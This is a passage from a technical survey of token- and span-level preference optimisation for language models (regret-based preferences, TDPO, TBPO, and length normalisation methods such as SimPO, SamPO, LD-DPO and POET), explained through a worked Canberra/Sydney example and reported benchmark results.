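Whether the value terms are errors depends on how people compare spans. Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people favour the span with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people favour the span with the smaller regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Where each action has a certain result, as it does when a language model adds a token to a prefix, regret is

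$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(R + V^*(\text{end})\big).$$

In one illustration of the regret model, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another avoids an imminent crash but is scraped. The first car has the higher reward so far, but most people would probably prefer what the second one did, as the regret model predicts.

Regret has the same form as the right-hand side of the span identity, but with the opposite sign. The sum of implicit token rewards is therefore the right score for annotators who judge by regret, even if the spans start and end in different places. The values differ slightly, however. Regret in the original model is never negative because it measures the distance from the best action. DPO's value is a smoothed average that includes the KL penalty, so a good token such as "Canberra" can score above zero.

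Knox and colleagues tested the model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short stretches of driving in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour. The two stretches in each pair were equally long, so the experiment provides little evidence about spans of unequal length. The model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in a domain they do not know well.

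Ordinary preference pairs cannot show whether regret or summed reward better describes how annotators judge text. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that both accounts predict the same preferences when two spans have the same start, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all three conditions. The accounts predict different preferences only when annotators judge pieces of responses, and then the instructions may matter.

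Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one account or the other, again in tasks with a series of decisions. Showing people the relevant quantity, or training them to use it, brought their choices close to the intended account. Changing only the question had a significant effect only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, training people to use one of the accounts had no effect on their choices in a new domain, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Anyone collecting span labels therefore can't assume that a carefully worded question will produce judgements of regret.

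*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret as the preference score for language models and derives a closed-form update like DPO's. The idea was already used in token-level DPO two years earlier.

### TDPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method called TDPO that removes the partition functions even when the prefixes differ. It starts from a different objective. At each prefix, the policy should favour tokens with a high advantage under the reference model, minus a KL penalty for departing from that model. The advantage is

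$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) = Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) - V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s),$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the policy writes $a$ and the reference model writes everything after it. $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is the average of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference model's own next tokens. The best policy for this objective satisfies

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s),$$

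which contains the troublesome partition function.

The derivation then rewrites the Bradley–Terry model in terms of advantages. By the same cancellation as before, a response's reward equals $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at the prompt plus the sum of its advantages. The value at the prompt is common to both responses, so

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^w, y_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t^l, y_t^l)\right).$$

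This is the regret model for complete responses. Since $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ is an average of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it contains the same $\beta \log Z(s)$, and the subtraction inside each advantage removes it:

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

After "The capital is the city of", the KL divergence is 0.12, so "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.1 × (0.38 + 0.12) = 0.05 and "Sydney" has an advantage of −0.05. These figures are correct because the reference model's average outcome from that prefix is 0.05. The cancellation happens within a single prefix and does not depend on the other response.

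Adding up the KL terms along a response gives its sequential KL divergence, $D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))$. If $m$ is DPO's scaled margin, the first version of the method has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO1}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \beta D(y_l) + \beta D(y_w)\big).$$

DPO has no such KL term because its values are defined under the assumption that the optimal policy, rather than the reference model, will write the rest of the response. The two losses express the same Bradley–Terry model but differ in this assumption.

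Minimising the TDPO1 loss pulls the policy towards the reference model along rejected responses and pushes it away along chosen ones. Zeng and colleagues wanted the first effect, since they had observed that DPO drifts faster from the reference model on rejected responses, but they thought the second could make training unstable. TDPO2 therefore treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, and multiplies the whole correction by a coefficient $\alpha$:

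$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO2}} = -\log \sigma\big(m - \alpha[\beta D(y_l) - \mathrm{sg}(\beta D(y_w))]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the part that passes on no gradient.

In the worked example, suppose the two responses' KL terms differ only by the 0.12 at "the city of". DPO has a scaled margin of 0.18 and a loss of 0.607. TDPO1 lowers the margin to 0.168 and raises the loss to 0.613, while TDPO2 with $\alpha$ = 0.5 gives a margin of 0.174 and a loss of 0.610. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the policy back towards equal probabilities for the two cities, which would undo a useful correction. A KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, whether or not the change is an improvement.

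TDPO still uses one label for each response pair. Its token-level part controls drift at each prefix but adds no information about which tokens caused the preference. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reuses TDPO2's KL difference as the token-level part of a loss for models that describe images, again without token labels. The published formula gives this term the opposite sign in a loss to be minimised, which would push the policy away from the reference model on rejected responses. This may be a notation error.

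Zeng and colleagues first tested TDPO on IMDb film reviews. They trained a GPT-2 Large model to continue reviews in a positive tone and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. For a given distance from the reference model, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO, and TDPO2 achieved the highest. Values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 gave tighter control over drift from the reference model but made the reward harder to raise, so they used 0.5 in the other experiments.

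They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Accuracy measures the trained models' responses against the chosen ones in the test set, and entropy measures the variety among 25 sampled responses:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| TDPO1 | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO2 | 67.3% | 4.92 |

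The gain in variety appears with TDPO1, so it may well come from the KL term. Most of the gain in accuracy appears only with TDPO2, whose stopped gradient and coefficient $\alpha$ do not follow from the derivation. The accuracy result therefore only weakly supports the theory, although it may be a good reason to use the method.

### TBPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that methods such as TDPO still model a preference between whole responses. Their own method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), applies the Bradley–Terry model separately at every position. It compares the token at position $t$ of the chosen response with the token at position $t$ of the rejected response:

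$$P(y_t^w \succ y_t^l \mid s_t^w, s_t^l) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_t^w) - S(s_t^l, y_t^l)\big).$$

The score $S$ is $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the version called TBPO-Q and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in TBPO-A. Substituting TDPO's formulas turns the difference between the scores into

$$m_t = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t^l \mid s_t^l)} - \log w_t\right].$$

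The weight $w_t$ contains everything that depends only on the prefixes. For TBPO-Q it is $Z(s_t^l)/Z(s_t^w)$, and for TBPO-A its logarithm is the KL divergence at the rejected prefix minus the KL divergence at the chosen prefix. If the prefixes are identical, $w_t$ is 1 and $m_t$ is the margin of the same-prefix loss.

TBPO-Q estimates $\log Z$ with a small neural network attached to the language model's last layer. The network trains alongside the policy, but its gradients do not update the language model. TBPO-A estimates each KL divergence from a single token drawn from the reference model. If $\rho$ is the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's, the estimate is $(\rho - 1) - \log \rho$, which is never negative and is correct on average. After "the city of", the estimate is 0.082 if the token drawn is "Canberra" and 0.158 if it is "Sydney". The average of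 the two is the true KL divergence, 0.12.

To train the policy, TBPO fits the odds that the model assigns at each position to the odds in the data. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Different convex functions give different losses, and one choice gives the logistic loss of DPO. With the default settings of Nguyen and colleagues, the loss works out as

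$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{4}\left(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1\right),$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. At a margin of zero, this loss pushes on $m_t$ exactly as hard as the logistic loss does. As the margin grows, the logistic push fades to nothing, whereas this one only falls to half its initial strength. TBPO thus keeps pushing at positions that the model already ranks correctly.

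Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback and averaged their scores on six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. They tested the version with $w_t$ fixed at 1 only on Llama:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |
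| TBPO with $w_t$ = 1 | – | 68.4 |

On school mathematics problems, both versions of TBPO scored between four and five points above DPO's 34.9% on Mistral, and the gain on Llama was about as large. In 200 HH dialogues, two judge models picked TBPO's answers over the dataset's chosen answers at least 95% of the time, compared with 86–88% for DPO. TBPO's answers were also shorter. Training with TBPO took 41–54% longer than with DPO.

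Fixing $w_t$ at 1 removes the correction for different prefixes and reduces the gain over DPO on Llama by about half, so the correction seems to help. The remaining gain is harder to explain, because without the correction the loss compares scores from prefixes of different value as though they were equivalent. The shape of the loss alone is an unlikely cause, since a Bregman loss on whole responses did slightly worse than DPO on both models. The other differences from DPO include averaging over positions and ignoring the end of the longer response.

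### Response labels at single positions

The data contain no token-level preferences, so TBPO treats the token from the chosen response as the winner at every position. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this does more than copy the response label, because the label implies a series of comparisons between longer and longer partial responses. They say these comparisons reward a good start that the model then maintains. They call the method a surrogate derived from response preferences and do not claim that better local choices always suffice.

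There is a reasonable case for this where two responses diverge. If the reference model wrote both, and "Canberra" leads to correct answers more often than "the" does, responses that continue with "Canberra" will win more often across many pairs. Any single label may favour the worse word, but the average indicates which word tends to lead to better responses.

After that point, the choice of score matters. In the worked example, the next comparison is between the full stop after "Canberra" and "city" after "the". Under the reference model assumed above, the first partial response is certain to be correct and the second has an even chance, so the expected rewards are 0.1 and 0.05. TBPO-Q scores exactly these outcomes, and the response label agrees with them on average. The correct weight is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, which accounts for the whole difference in expected reward. Neither token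 was a real choice, so the optimal policy leaves both probabilities unchanged.

TBPO-A scores the same two tokens by their advantages, which are both zero. Its Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that each will win half the time. The full stop will win more often than that in the labels because it belongs to a correct answer. Training will then raise the full stop's estimated advantage and lower that of "city", although the difference in quality lies in the text before them.

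Nguyen and colleagues say the two versions perform almost equally because they estimate the same correction. But the corrections differ by the values $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the two prefixes, and in this case the weight is 0.61 for one version and 1 for the other. The choice of version made little difference to overall benchmark scores, but this does not establish that either version gives credit to the right tokens.

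The proofs also require more than the data provide. In them, the preference for one partial response over another is the product of the probabilities at each position. For two copies of "The capital is", this product is 1/8 in either direction, although two identical texts should each win half the time. Another step swaps the winner and the loser at one position while keeping the order of the earlier positions. A dataset with one label per pair never contains this case, because reversing the label reverses every position.

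An experiment with wrong labels partly addresses this concern. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the training pairs, Llama's average score fell by about three points but stayed above its score with DPO trained on clean labels. However, these swaps were random. Copying a label to harmless words produces errors that follow patterns, such as penalising the words that usually come before a mistake, and averaging over more data may not remove them.

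### Matching by position

TBPO's other assumption concerns matching, which means deciding which parts of one response correspond to which parts of the other. It pairs the tokens by counting from the start and stops when the shorter response ends. In the worked example, this gives five comparisons:

| Position | Chosen token | Rejected token | Same prefix? | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
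| 1–3 | The capital is | The capital is | Yes | None, because the pushes cancel |
| 4 | Canberra | the | Yes | Raises "Canberra", lowers "the" |
| 5 | . | city | No | Raises the full stop, lowers "city" |
| 6–8 | – | of Sydney . | – | None, because the chosen response has ended |

The loss compares "Canberra" with "the" and leaves out "Sydney", the only wrong word in either response. Training on this pair makes the policy less likely to begin the phrase "the city of", but it does not directly discourage "Sydney" once the policy has written that phrase. Ordinary DPO does lower the probability of "Sydney", though it also lowers the probabilities of the harmless words.

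Small changes in wording also change the pairing. If the chosen response were "It is Canberra.", its four tokens would be paired with "The", "capital", "is" and "the". "Canberra" would now be compared with "is", and the two uses of "is" would no longer be paired. The weight $w_t$ can't correct this mismatch, since it adjusts for the value of the two prefixes and not for whether the tokens have the same role in their sentences.

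Matching tokens by position works better when two responses share a long opening and the first difference decides the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which three-quarters of the students in a grade have a computer at home and 20 do not. Their model immediately writes that a quarter of the total is 20 and reaches 80, while the baseline starts by subtracting 20 from 75 and never reaches the right answer. Wrong first steps like this may explain why the method helped so much in mathematics, but the paper's experiments do not separate the effect of the comparison at the first difference from the effect of later comparisons. Training on the first difference alone, or pairing the later tokens at random, would show how much the matching contributes.

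## Sums, averages and truncation when lengths differ

TBPO pairs tokens one to one and ignores the end of the longer response. A method that compares "Canberra" with the whole phrase "the city of Sydney" has one log-ratio on one side and four on the other. Adding the log-ratios gives 0.8 for "Canberra" and −1.0 for the longer span, a difference of 1.8. Averaging them gives 0.8 and −0.25, a difference of 1.05.

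The choice matters because log-ratios can drift together, as they did in the Pythia runs, where the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell. If every log-ratio in the example falls by 0.1, the sum for "Canberra" becomes 0.7 and the sum for the longer span becomes −1.4. The difference between the sums grows by 0.3, to 2.1, although the policy has learned nothing about capitals. The averages become 0.7 and −0.35, which still differ by 1.05. In general, a change of $d$ in every log-ratio changes the difference between the sums by $d(n_w - n_l)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the token counts of the two spans. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, justifies averaging on the grounds that part of the gap between two sums reflects length and not quality when lengths differ.

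Averaging also weakens the signal from the one wrong word. "Sydney" adds −0.6 to the sum but only −0.15 to the average. Its weight in the gradient also falls to a quarter, while "Canberra" keeps its full weight.

### Token counts and content

The number of tokens in a span depends partly on wording and partly on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. "The city of Canberra" and "Canberra" name the same place, but the first has four tokens and the second has one. A tokeniser might also cut "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". Suppose "Can" has a log-ratio of 0.8, and "berra" has a log-ratio of 0 because it was almost certain to follow "Can" both before and after training. The sum is still 0.8, as it would be for a single token with that log-ratio, but the average drops to 0.4.

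*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) used plain log-probabilities to test whether language models prefer the grammatical form of a verb, including cases where the singular takes two tokens and the plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular always had the higher average log-probability per token, so dividing by length corrected too much. This is probably because the second piece of a word is easy to predict from the first.

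Sums also give the right answer once the policy is optimal. In the earlier example with two cities, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are 0.017 for "Canberra" and −0.083 for "the city of Sydney". They differ by 0.1, exactly the difference in reward. Averaging over tokens changes the second figure to −0.021 and shrinks the difference to 0.038. Length distorts a sum only when training has moved the log-ratios for reasons unrelated to the preference.

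The choice between summing and averaging also depends on how people judge faults. Summing is suitable if a mistake matters equally however much harmless text surrounds it, and averaging if people respond to the density of faults. If four words with log-ratios of 0 turned the rejected span into "the large and lively harbour city of Sydney", its sum would stay at −1.0 but its average would halve to −0.125, even though the longer phrase is just as wrong about the capital. Density is a more plausible standard for faults such as repetition or clumsy phrasing.

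People don't judge text token by token. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats a response's length in tokens and its length in units of feedback as independent measures. For ordinary DPO, the length in units of feedback is always one, because an annotator gives one judgement on the complete response.

### A penalty for length

Most work on unequal lengths concerns whole responses, where DPO tends to make models verbose. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on the HH dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Annotators only slightly preferred longer responses, with chosen responses in HH averaging 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The DPO models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation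 with length on responses from the datasets, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the models' own answers, so checking only dataset responses would have missed the problem.

Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for every token a response contains. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the partition function still cancels. With $m$ as the scaled margin and $|y|$ as the number of tokens in $y$, the loss is

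$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

When the chosen response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair than it would if the chosen response were shorter. In the worked example, $\alpha$ = 0.01 lowers the scaled margin from 0.18 to 0.15 and raises the loss from 0.607 to 0.621. Every token gets a slightly stronger push, but the harmless "city" still gets the same push as "Sydney".

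At a given $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter and had no statistically significant effect on how often GPT-4 preferred them. Penalised models did better when answers were equally long. With a small $\beta$, their answers were as long as those of unpenalised models with $\beta$ = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on Reddit. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so this bias probably doesn't explain the results.

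Preference labels alone cannot determine the right size of the penalty. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a bias parameter for each annotator to the DPO margin when only one response has a stated attribute. For length, the attribute is having at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response, as in the worked example, where the rejected response has seven words and the other has four. They prove that differences between annotators' biases can be identified from the labels but the average bias cannot, because a bias that everyone shares predicts the same labels as a real advantage of long answers. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the preference for length to keep. On a dataset with 227 real annotators, their method removed about half of the increase in length that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

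A length penalty can also have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added one to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The responses became shorter as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. They did not test this with DPO but expect the same kind of substitution there.

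### Averages over whole responses

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's score with the average log-probability of a response's tokens and drop the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the lead that the chosen response should have. They argue that a model's average log-probability is close to the quantity that guides it when it writes. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, SimPO won 21.5% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after correction for length, against 15.1% for DPO. Without the division by length, SimPO fell to 11.9% and wrote long, repetitive text.

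Averaging would help DPO less than this ablation suggests, because the reference model already offsets part of the length effect. The log-probabilities of the policy and the reference model both fall as a response gets longer, and the log-ratio subtracts one from the other. The rank correlation between average log-probability and response length was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

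Other developers keep the reference model and average the log-ratios. In the worked example, the chosen response then scores 0.2 and the rejected one −0.1. The difference is only 0.3, so $\beta$ must be larger. *Limite 1B* uses $\beta$ = 5, which gives a scaled margin of 1.5. Each token's log-ratio then has the same coefficient as under ordinary DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1 for a 50-token response, or $\beta$ = 0.01 for a 500-token response. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also sets a separate coefficient for scores per token.

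Averaging also undoes two of DPO's cancellations. First, the upward push on the shared words "The capital is" is divided by five and the downward push by eight, so training on this pair makes those words more probable. Second, if people compared average rewards, the loss would contain $\beta \log Z(x)$ divided by each response's length. These terms cancel only when the lengths are equal, but the method omits them even when the lengths differ.

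The results for averaged log-ratios are mixed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open language model, reports that averaging was the only one of three methods to improve on the starting model, and the final version used it. Its mean score was 56.1, against 55.2 for ordinary DPO. But the two runs also differed in $\beta$ and in learning rate, which was five times lower with averaging, so the cause of the gain is unclear. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which weights the log-ratios of different tokens, found that adding length normalisation significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to training for a high average reward per token at the expense of the total.

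Dividing by length also weakens the penalty on each token of a long, bad response. Each token in a rejected response of 80 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a response of eight. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this effect in GRPO, which divides by length too, so training only on bad answers encourages longer answers. When the researchers removed the division, their broader results on good and bad answers stayed the same.

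### Equal numbers of tokens

Another way to remove the effect of drift is to score the same number of tokens in both responses. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, do this by drawing tokens at random. If $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, their method, SamPO, replaces the scaled margin with

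$$\beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \ell_t^w - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \ell_t^l, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|),$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are random sets of positions. In the worked example, SamPO keeps all five chosen tokens and draws five of the eight rejected ones. "Sydney" is among them with a probability of 5/8. Before scaling by $\beta$, the margin can be anything from 0.9 to 2.0 and averages 1.5, which is the difference between the two averages, 0.3, times the shorter length. SamPO is therefore a noisy version of averaging in which shorter pairs count for less. Lu and colleagues prefer it to plain averaging because it preserves the variation among tokens.

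To isolate the effect of length, they split UltraFeedback into pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on 27,000 pairs of each kind. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

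DPO collapsed when trained on the pairs with shorter chosen responses, and SamPO prevented most of the damage on the same data. This is strong evidence that unequal token counts can harm training, although SamPO's gain on the full dataset was below one point. Lu and colleagues also tested averaged log-ratios, rescaled by the mean length of the two responses. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 14.5% for this version, 15.0% for DPO and 17.6% for SamPO.

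In the same study, SimPO sometimes made answers too short. On HH, a Pythia model trained with SimPO wrote 15 tokens on average, compared with 250 for DPO, and one of its replies was just "Sure!" Its answers often left out necessary content, but GPT-4 still preferred them to the supervised model's answers 79% of the time. On Reddit summaries, its outputs were extremely short and some were ungrammatical, and GPT-4 preferred them 33% of the time.

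LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps the excess tokens but discounts them. Let $k$ be the length of the shorter response. If the discount applies to both models' probabilities, a response's score is $\beta$ times

$$\sum_{t \le k} \ell_t + \lambda \sum_{t > k} \ell_t, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter one. In the example, the first five rejected tokens sum to −0.1 and the last three to −0.7. With $\lambda$ = 0.5 the rejected response scores −0.45, and the margin before scaling by $\beta$ is 1.45 instead of 1.8.

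Liu and colleagues compared the method with others on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and include a correction for length:

| Method | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 393 |
| Length penalty | 41.1% | 318 |
| SimPO | 39.1% | 374 |
| SamPO | 40.8% | 368 |
| LD-DPO | 44.0% | 308 |

SamPO's lead over DPO is much smaller here than in Lu and colleagues' test on a Llama 3 model of the same size, where SamPO had a win rate of 32.0% and DPO 23.2%. LD-DPO may have an advantage in the comparison because Liu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on the benchmarks they report. The best value was between 0.3 and 0.6 for the three instruction-tuned models. Performance fell when $\lambda$ was 0, so the excess tokens contain some useful information.

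Their explanation of verbosity is less convincing. It relies on the loss having a larger derivative with respect to the probability of the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But training changes the model's parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the probability of its own response, which cancels the imbalance. Chosen and rejected tokens in the worked example therefore had the same coefficient of 0.046. *AdaDPO* (2026) also attributes verbosity to an imbalance in the gradients, and rescales the loss for each pair to remove it. It beat DPO on length-corrected win rate in 81% of the settings tested, and the improvement was associated with shorter answers. This shows that rescaling can help but doesn't establish why.

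### Truncation to the shorter length

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POET, which cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one and then applies the usual loss. In the example, the rejected response becomes "The capital is the city", which scores −0.1. The margin before scaling drops from 1.8 to 1.1, and "Sydney" is no longer in the training data.

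Xiao and colleagues prove that comparing truncated responses leads to the same optimal policy as comparing complete ones, if the comparison includes the value of the prefix each response has reached. This would also hold for unequal lengths, because both responses start from the same point. Equal lengths help in practice because they remove the effect of drift.

The available labels are for complete responses and don't include the value of an unfinished one. In the two-city case, "The capital is the city" could still end in "Canberra", so its value is 0.062. The finished correct answer has a reward of 0.1, so the difference should be 0.038. But the original label comes from comparing the correct answer with a finished wrong one, where the difference was 0.1.

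To see how often truncation changes the ranking, Xiao and colleagues had models complete the shortened responses and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking survived in 91.4%, 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in three datasets. They then trained four models with DPO, with and without truncation, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Length-corrected: DPO | Length-corrected: POET | Uncorrected: DPO | Uncorrected: POET |
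|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9% | 24.7% | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 65.9% | 70.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 78.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 72.2% |

The gain is large for the two base models. The gain for the instruct models, which had more training beforehand, is smaller and depends on the correction for length. The Llama instruct model fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, which has no such correction.

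Tests by Xiao and colleagues suggest that POET's success comes more from equal token counts than from its focus on early tokens, although they credit the latter. On the Mistral model, cutting each response to half its own length gave 17.2%, while cutting both to the length of the shorter one gave 24.7%. SamPO, which samples tokens from the whole response and so doesn't favour early ones, reached 22.4%, achieving about four-fifths of POET's gain.

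Truncation works best when the important difference comes early. In a test on harmful requests, where a refusal usually begins in the first few words, truncation raised the Mistral model's share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1%. But with SimPO as the loss, POET lowered the length-corrected win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset where 93.8% of rankings survived. Xiao and colleagues warn against truncation when the decisive token is near the end, as in a mathematical answer. The worked example has the same problem on a small scale.

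### How much the early tokens reveal

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, found that the beginning of a response often suffices to tell which of two is better. They kept only the first part of each response in several preference datasets, trained reward models on what remained, and measured how often the models ranked complete test responses correctly:

| Part of each response kept | Skywork data | RLHFlow data |
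|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9% | 66.0% |
| First 50% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| First 40% | 76.4% | 69.7% |

Accuracy on the Skywork data was still 69.9% with a quarter of each response. DPO models trained on truncated responses also did about as well as those trained on full ones. The preprint of *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports the same pattern for responses written by people, so the pattern isn't only a product of how language models write.

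This form of truncation keeps a fixed share of each response and leaves the lengths unequal. It would also fail on the worked example, where the first halves of the responses are "The capital" and "The capital is the", and neither names a city. Such cases are hidden in the averages, which show that the opening usually predicts the label but not that it caused the label. A careful writer may begin well and also make fewer mistakes later. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on openings may improve test scores while leaving a model further from what people value.

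### From whole responses to single spans

All these rules can be applied to "Canberra" and "the city of Sydney". The table gives the scores before scaling by $\beta$, with a penalty of $\alpha$ = 0.01 at $\beta$ = 0.1 and a discount of $\lambda$ = 0.5. The last column shows the difference after every log-ratio has fallen by 0.1:

| Rule | "Canberra" | "the city of Sydney" | Difference | After the fall |
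|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Sum with length penalty | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Random sample of one token, on average | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Discount on excess tokens | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Truncation to one token | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty carries over most easily because it is a fixed amount per token. It keeps the full weight of "Sydney", but it can't adjust to a drift that changes during training. The difference also still grows by 0.3.

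Random sampling suits long responses better than short spans, because most samples from a response of hundreds of tokens resemble the whole. In this example, SamPO would draw a single token from the longer span and miss "Sydney" three times out of four.

Truncation and discounting both assume that early tokens matter more, but the evidence for this comes from whole responses. In short English phrases, the most informative word often comes last. Cutting "the city of Sydney" to one token leaves only "the" to compare with "Canberra", which is the comparison that TBPO makes.

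Averaging is the most direct remaining way to protect a span score from drift, but it dilutes a mistake among harmless words. A weighted average can reduce the dilution. RLHF-V's normaliser gives changed tokens more weight than unchanged ones, and optimal transport can assign weights to individual tokens. Any average over spans of different lengths also affects the value terms. Both spans here start from a prefix with a value of 0.083, which cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. Dividing one sum by one token and the other by four leaves three-quarters of that value in the difference, or about 0.062, which is unrelated to either city.

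## Matching parts of one response to parts of the other

Comparing "Canberra" with "the city of Sydney" assumes that the two spans correspond. Two common methods of matching spans give different answers for the worked example.

One way to match two responses is with a text diff, which programmers use to compare versions of a file. It finds the words that both responses contain in the same order, then pairs whatever lies between them. If the responses are "The capital is Canberra." and "The capital is the city of Sydney.", they share "The capital is" and the full stop, so the diff pairs "Canberra" with "the city of Sydney", one token against four. Another way is to pair each token with the one closest to it in meaning, which matches "Canberra" with "Sydney" and leaves "the city of" without a counterpart.

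The match by meaning compares one token with one token, so a fall shared by all log-ratios cancels. The diff's advantage is that its two spans start from the same prefix. In the earlier two-city case, the sums for these spans therefore give the true difference in reward, 0.1, while the match by meaning gives only 0.079 because it leaves out the word "the". But the diff guarantees a shared prefix only for the first difference, because the text before any later one differs between the two responses.

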